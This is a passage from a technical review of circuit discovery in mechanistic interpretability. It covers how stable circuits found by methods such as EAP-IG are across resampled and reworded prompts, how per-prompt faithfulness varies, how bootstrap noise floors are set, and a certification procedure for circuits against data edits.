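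The standard deviation of EAP scores often exceeded their mean. Méloux and colleagues describe this as noise that the approximation adds, but EAP scores generally had smaller means and smaller standard deviations than the exact scores. The ratio of standard deviation to mean rose because the means shrank more, so part of the problem is that EAP underestimates effects.

These ratios describe single prompts. An average over 100 independent prompts has a relative standard error of 5% if the ratio is 0.5, and 10% if it is 1. That is precise enough to identify the strongest edges but not to rank edges close to the cut-off. Using more prompts would reduce this error but would not correct a systematic error, such as EAP's estimate of −3 for an effect of −2.

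To see how circuits vary, Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap resamples of each data set. The data sets were IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement, and the models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They also tried paraphrased prompts and new data from the same kind of source. The circuit error in the table is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model, averaged over the bootstrap circuits. The other columns give the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

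| Task | Model | Circuit error | Overlap: bootstrap | Overlap: new data | Overlap: paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-Instruct | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI | Llama | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement | Llama | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
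| Agreement | Llama-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

The average overlap under the bootstrap is 0.56. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and only GPT-2 small on agreement reaches it. But four of the Llama rows have a circuit error of 0.66 or more. These circuits don't reproduce the model's answers, so their instability is weak evidence about how the model performs the task. The Greater-Than rows and the IOI row for GPT-2 small are better evidence.

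Overlap is much higher with new data than under the bootstrap, which is odd because a bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing new data of the same size. For Llama on IOI, the circuit error also fell from 0.66 to 0.15 with new data. The two tests probably differed in more than the resampling, and the bootstrap figures may overstate how much circuits vary between samples.

Small circuits also make the index coarse. Llama-Instruct's IOI circuits had between 3 and 12 edges, depending on the settings. Swapping one edge in a seven-edge circuit lowers the index to 0.75. In one comparison of settings, the index was 0.071 because the two circuits, with nine and six edges, shared only one edge.

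Some edges are much more stable than others. When Méloux and colleagues varied the data and settings together for GPT-2 small on Greater-Than, 464 edges appeared in at least one of 330 circuits, but only a handful appeared in more than 80% of them. The most frequent edge, from a late MLP block to the output, appeared in 92%, so a claim about that edge is much safer than a claim about the whole circuit.

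### Prompts that use different circuits

Some of the variation between samples comes from the scoring method. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits, separately for each template. Circuits from CEAP overlapped across sets about as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more, on four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

Better scoring doesn't remove the differences between templates. Wu and colleagues also found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges, although circuits within each group overlapped substantially. An average over both groups therefore depends on how many prompts come from each. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase it in countless ways.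 Their evidence covers a few narrow tasks, but it gives another reason to resample or remove whole templates as well as single prompts.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using two deliberately mixed tasks. Half the prompts were addition problems and half were entity-binding prompts, which ask which object is in a given box. They scored each circuit so that 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a network with every edge patched. The mixed circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. The addition-only circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding-only circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit and 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit.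 A high score therefore doesn't show that the prompts share one mechanism.

### The spread of faithfulness between prompts

A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full network's behaviour when the analyst ablates everything else, so that the other activations no longer carry information about the prompt. In 2023, Wang and others reported a faithfulness of 87% for the IOI circuit they identified in GPT-2 small, meaning that the circuit produced 87% of the full model's logit difference.

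Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the same circuit's faithfulness on individual prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores of tens of thousands of per cent. They argue that a circuit may be faithful only on average because very high and very low scores cancel out.

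The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after dividing. Wang and others averaged the logit differences first, then divided the circuit's average by the full model's. Dividing first and then averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores. In an invented example, the full model has a logit difference of 4 on each of 99 prompts and the circuit has 3.6, or 90%. On one more prompt, the model has 0.01 and the circuit has 1, or 10,000%. That one prompt raises the average of the percentages from 90% to 189%, while the ratio of the averages stays at about 90%.

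Wu and colleagues found that unfaithfulness, the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and its ideal value of 1, varied sharply even when they selected a separate circuit of the same size for each prompt. For one agreement template, with 826 edges per circuit, most prompts had low values but one reached 20. A circuit selected on average scores will suit some prompts better than others, but averaging can't have caused this spread, because each circuit was selected using only one prompt.

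They found that extreme values usually occur where the model's own effect is close to zero. Unfaithfulness is the gap between circuit and model divided by the model's effect, so a gap of 0.2 gives an unfaithfulness of 0.05 when the effect is 4 and 20 when the effect is 0.01. The gap itself tended to be larger on prompts with large effects. Prompts with small effects also spread their importance over more edges, so a fixed number of edges captures a smaller share of the total. Both patterns held up well across the tasks and templates they tested on two small models.

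Wu and colleagues call the spread in faithfulness largely benign. That is convincing for the extreme outliers, but less so for the wide middle range that Miller and colleagues found, because a few tiny denominators can't produce it. When Wu and colleagues averaged scores, they did so within single templates, where the circuits are mostly similar. Averaging over templates that use different circuits may still make faithfulness vary more.

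### Noise floors for comparing circuits

When a circuit scores lower on reworded prompts, the drop may be due to chance in which prompts were tested. To estimate how large a difference chance can produce, Rai and colleagues keep a circuit fixed, draw two bootstrap resamples of its 200 test prompts and record the difference in faithfulness between them. They repeat this 2,000 times and take the 95th percentile of the differences as the noise floor.

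Across 49 combinations of model and task variant, the median floor was 5.6 percentage points, with a range of 1.3 to 21.9. In another variant, the full model and the empty circuit had nearly equal outputs, so the denominator was again close to zero. The floor there was about 122 points, so the variant's only comparison was excluded.

They then tested whether the circuit for one variant of a task works on another variant, such as one with a different word order or more names. A circuit failed if it scored below the other variant's own circuit by more than the larger of the two floors. Of 136 pairs of variants, the circuits worked in both directions for 43, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7.

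The floors account only for the choice of test prompts. Rai and colleagues did not repeat the circuit search on resampled prompts, so some failures may be due to the particular 600 prompts used for discovery. They also found that edge overlap poorly predicts whether a circuit carries over. The median Jaccard index was about the same for pairs that worked in both directions (0.54) and pairs that worked in only one (0.55), though it was lower for pairs that worked in neither (0.45).

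### Certifying a circuit against changes to its data

Resampling shows how a circuit varies on the data sets that the analyst happens to draw. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee for every data set within r edits of the original, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one input. Their procedure works with any discovery algorithm that ignores the order of the inputs:

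1. Delete each input independently with probability p, and run the discovery algorithm on the rest.
2. Repeat this many times (1,000 in their experiments) and count how often the algorithm includes each component.
3. Certify a component as "in" if a statistical test shows that its probability of inclusion is above a threshold τ, and as "out" if its probability of exclusion is.
4. Abstain on all other components, and build the circuit from those certified as "in".

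To avoid bias, they use a separate set of runs to choose which of the two decisions to test for each component. They also correct for the number of components, so that the 99.9% confidence level applies to all the decisions jointly.

A short argument explains the guarantee. Suppose a second data set differs from the first by r edits, and the analyst applies the same random deletions to both. With probability p^r, the deletions remove every edited input. The remaining inputs are then identical, and so is the resulting circuit. A component's probability of inclusion can therefore differ between the two data sets by at most 1 − p^r. If it is above τ on the first, it stays above one half on the second as long as p^r ≥ 1.5 − τ, which gives

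$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

The argument holds however the inputs are chosen, so it covers even the worst possible edits. It requires the network, the discovery algorithm and its settings to stay the same.

| Data | Inputs | Deletion probability p | Threshold τ | Certified edits r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ImageNet class | 50 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1 |
| IOI | 100 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 9 |
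| Greater-Than | 100 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 50 |

The large guarantee for Greater-Than comes from deleting nearly every prompt in each run. A run keeps one prompt on average, and about 37% of the draws would keep none, so the result also depends on what the algorithm returns for an empty data set. A certified component is therefore roughly one that the algorithm selects on almost any single prompt. If half of the prompts used one circuit and half used another, single-prompt runs would split their votes, and the procedure would abstain on every component the two circuits don't share.

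The proof also doesn't fully support the theorem, which states that every certified decision stays the same after r edits. The proof only shows that the majority vote does. With the ImageNet settings, if a component is included in 96% of runs, the proof only guarantees that it will be included in more than 56% after one edit. That is still a majority, but it is below the 95% threshold, so a repeat of the procedure could abstain and leave the component out. Guaranteeing the same decision would take a larger margin. With p = 0.99, for example, a component included with 95% probability stays above a 90% threshold for up to five edits. Components on which the procedure first abstained have no guarantee and may enter the circuit later.

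For ResNet-101, an image network, one ordinary search took 1.0 seconds and 1,000 separate searches took 1,007 seconds. Anani and colleagues cut the time for 1,000 searches to 2.4 seconds by storing each image's scores and repeating only the averaging and selection. This shortcut requires each input's scores not to depend on the other inputs. An algorithm that removes edges one at a time and rescores the rest on the whole data set would need the full 1,000 searches.

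### Stable circuits that may still be wrong

A certificate does not show whether a circuit describes the network correctly. An algorithm that returned the same edges for every data set would pass certification with any settings. If a gradient approximation overrates the same edge on every prompt, that edge will be certified. If all the photographs of crocodiles show water, components that respond to water may be selected in nearly every run.

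Anani and colleagues therefore tested their circuits separately. On the three language tasks, which included a harder version of IOI, certified circuits matched the 100% accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits while using 38% to 75% fewer edges. For Greater-Than, the circuit shrank from 4% of the edges to 1%. They chose the deletion probability and threshold that did best on each task, which makes these figures somewhat optimistic.

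On ImageNet, certified circuits classified 95% of images correctly, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full network. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because image networks misclassify them, the certified circuits reached 94% and the full network 7%. Anani and colleagues take this as evidence that certification isolates the concept and discards misleading cues. But they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100% for crocodiles. The gap on ImageNet-A also means that the certified circuits and the network gave different answers on at least 87% of the images, so the circuits are a poor description of what the network does with those images, even if they are better classifiers.

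Even the correct circuit depends on how the analyst ablates the rest of the network. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so they knew what each edge did. One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. It counts as part of the circuit if the analyst replaces its activation with zeros, which destroys the positions, but not if the analyst uses its activation from another input, which changes nothing. A discovery algorithm could give either answer consistently on every data set.
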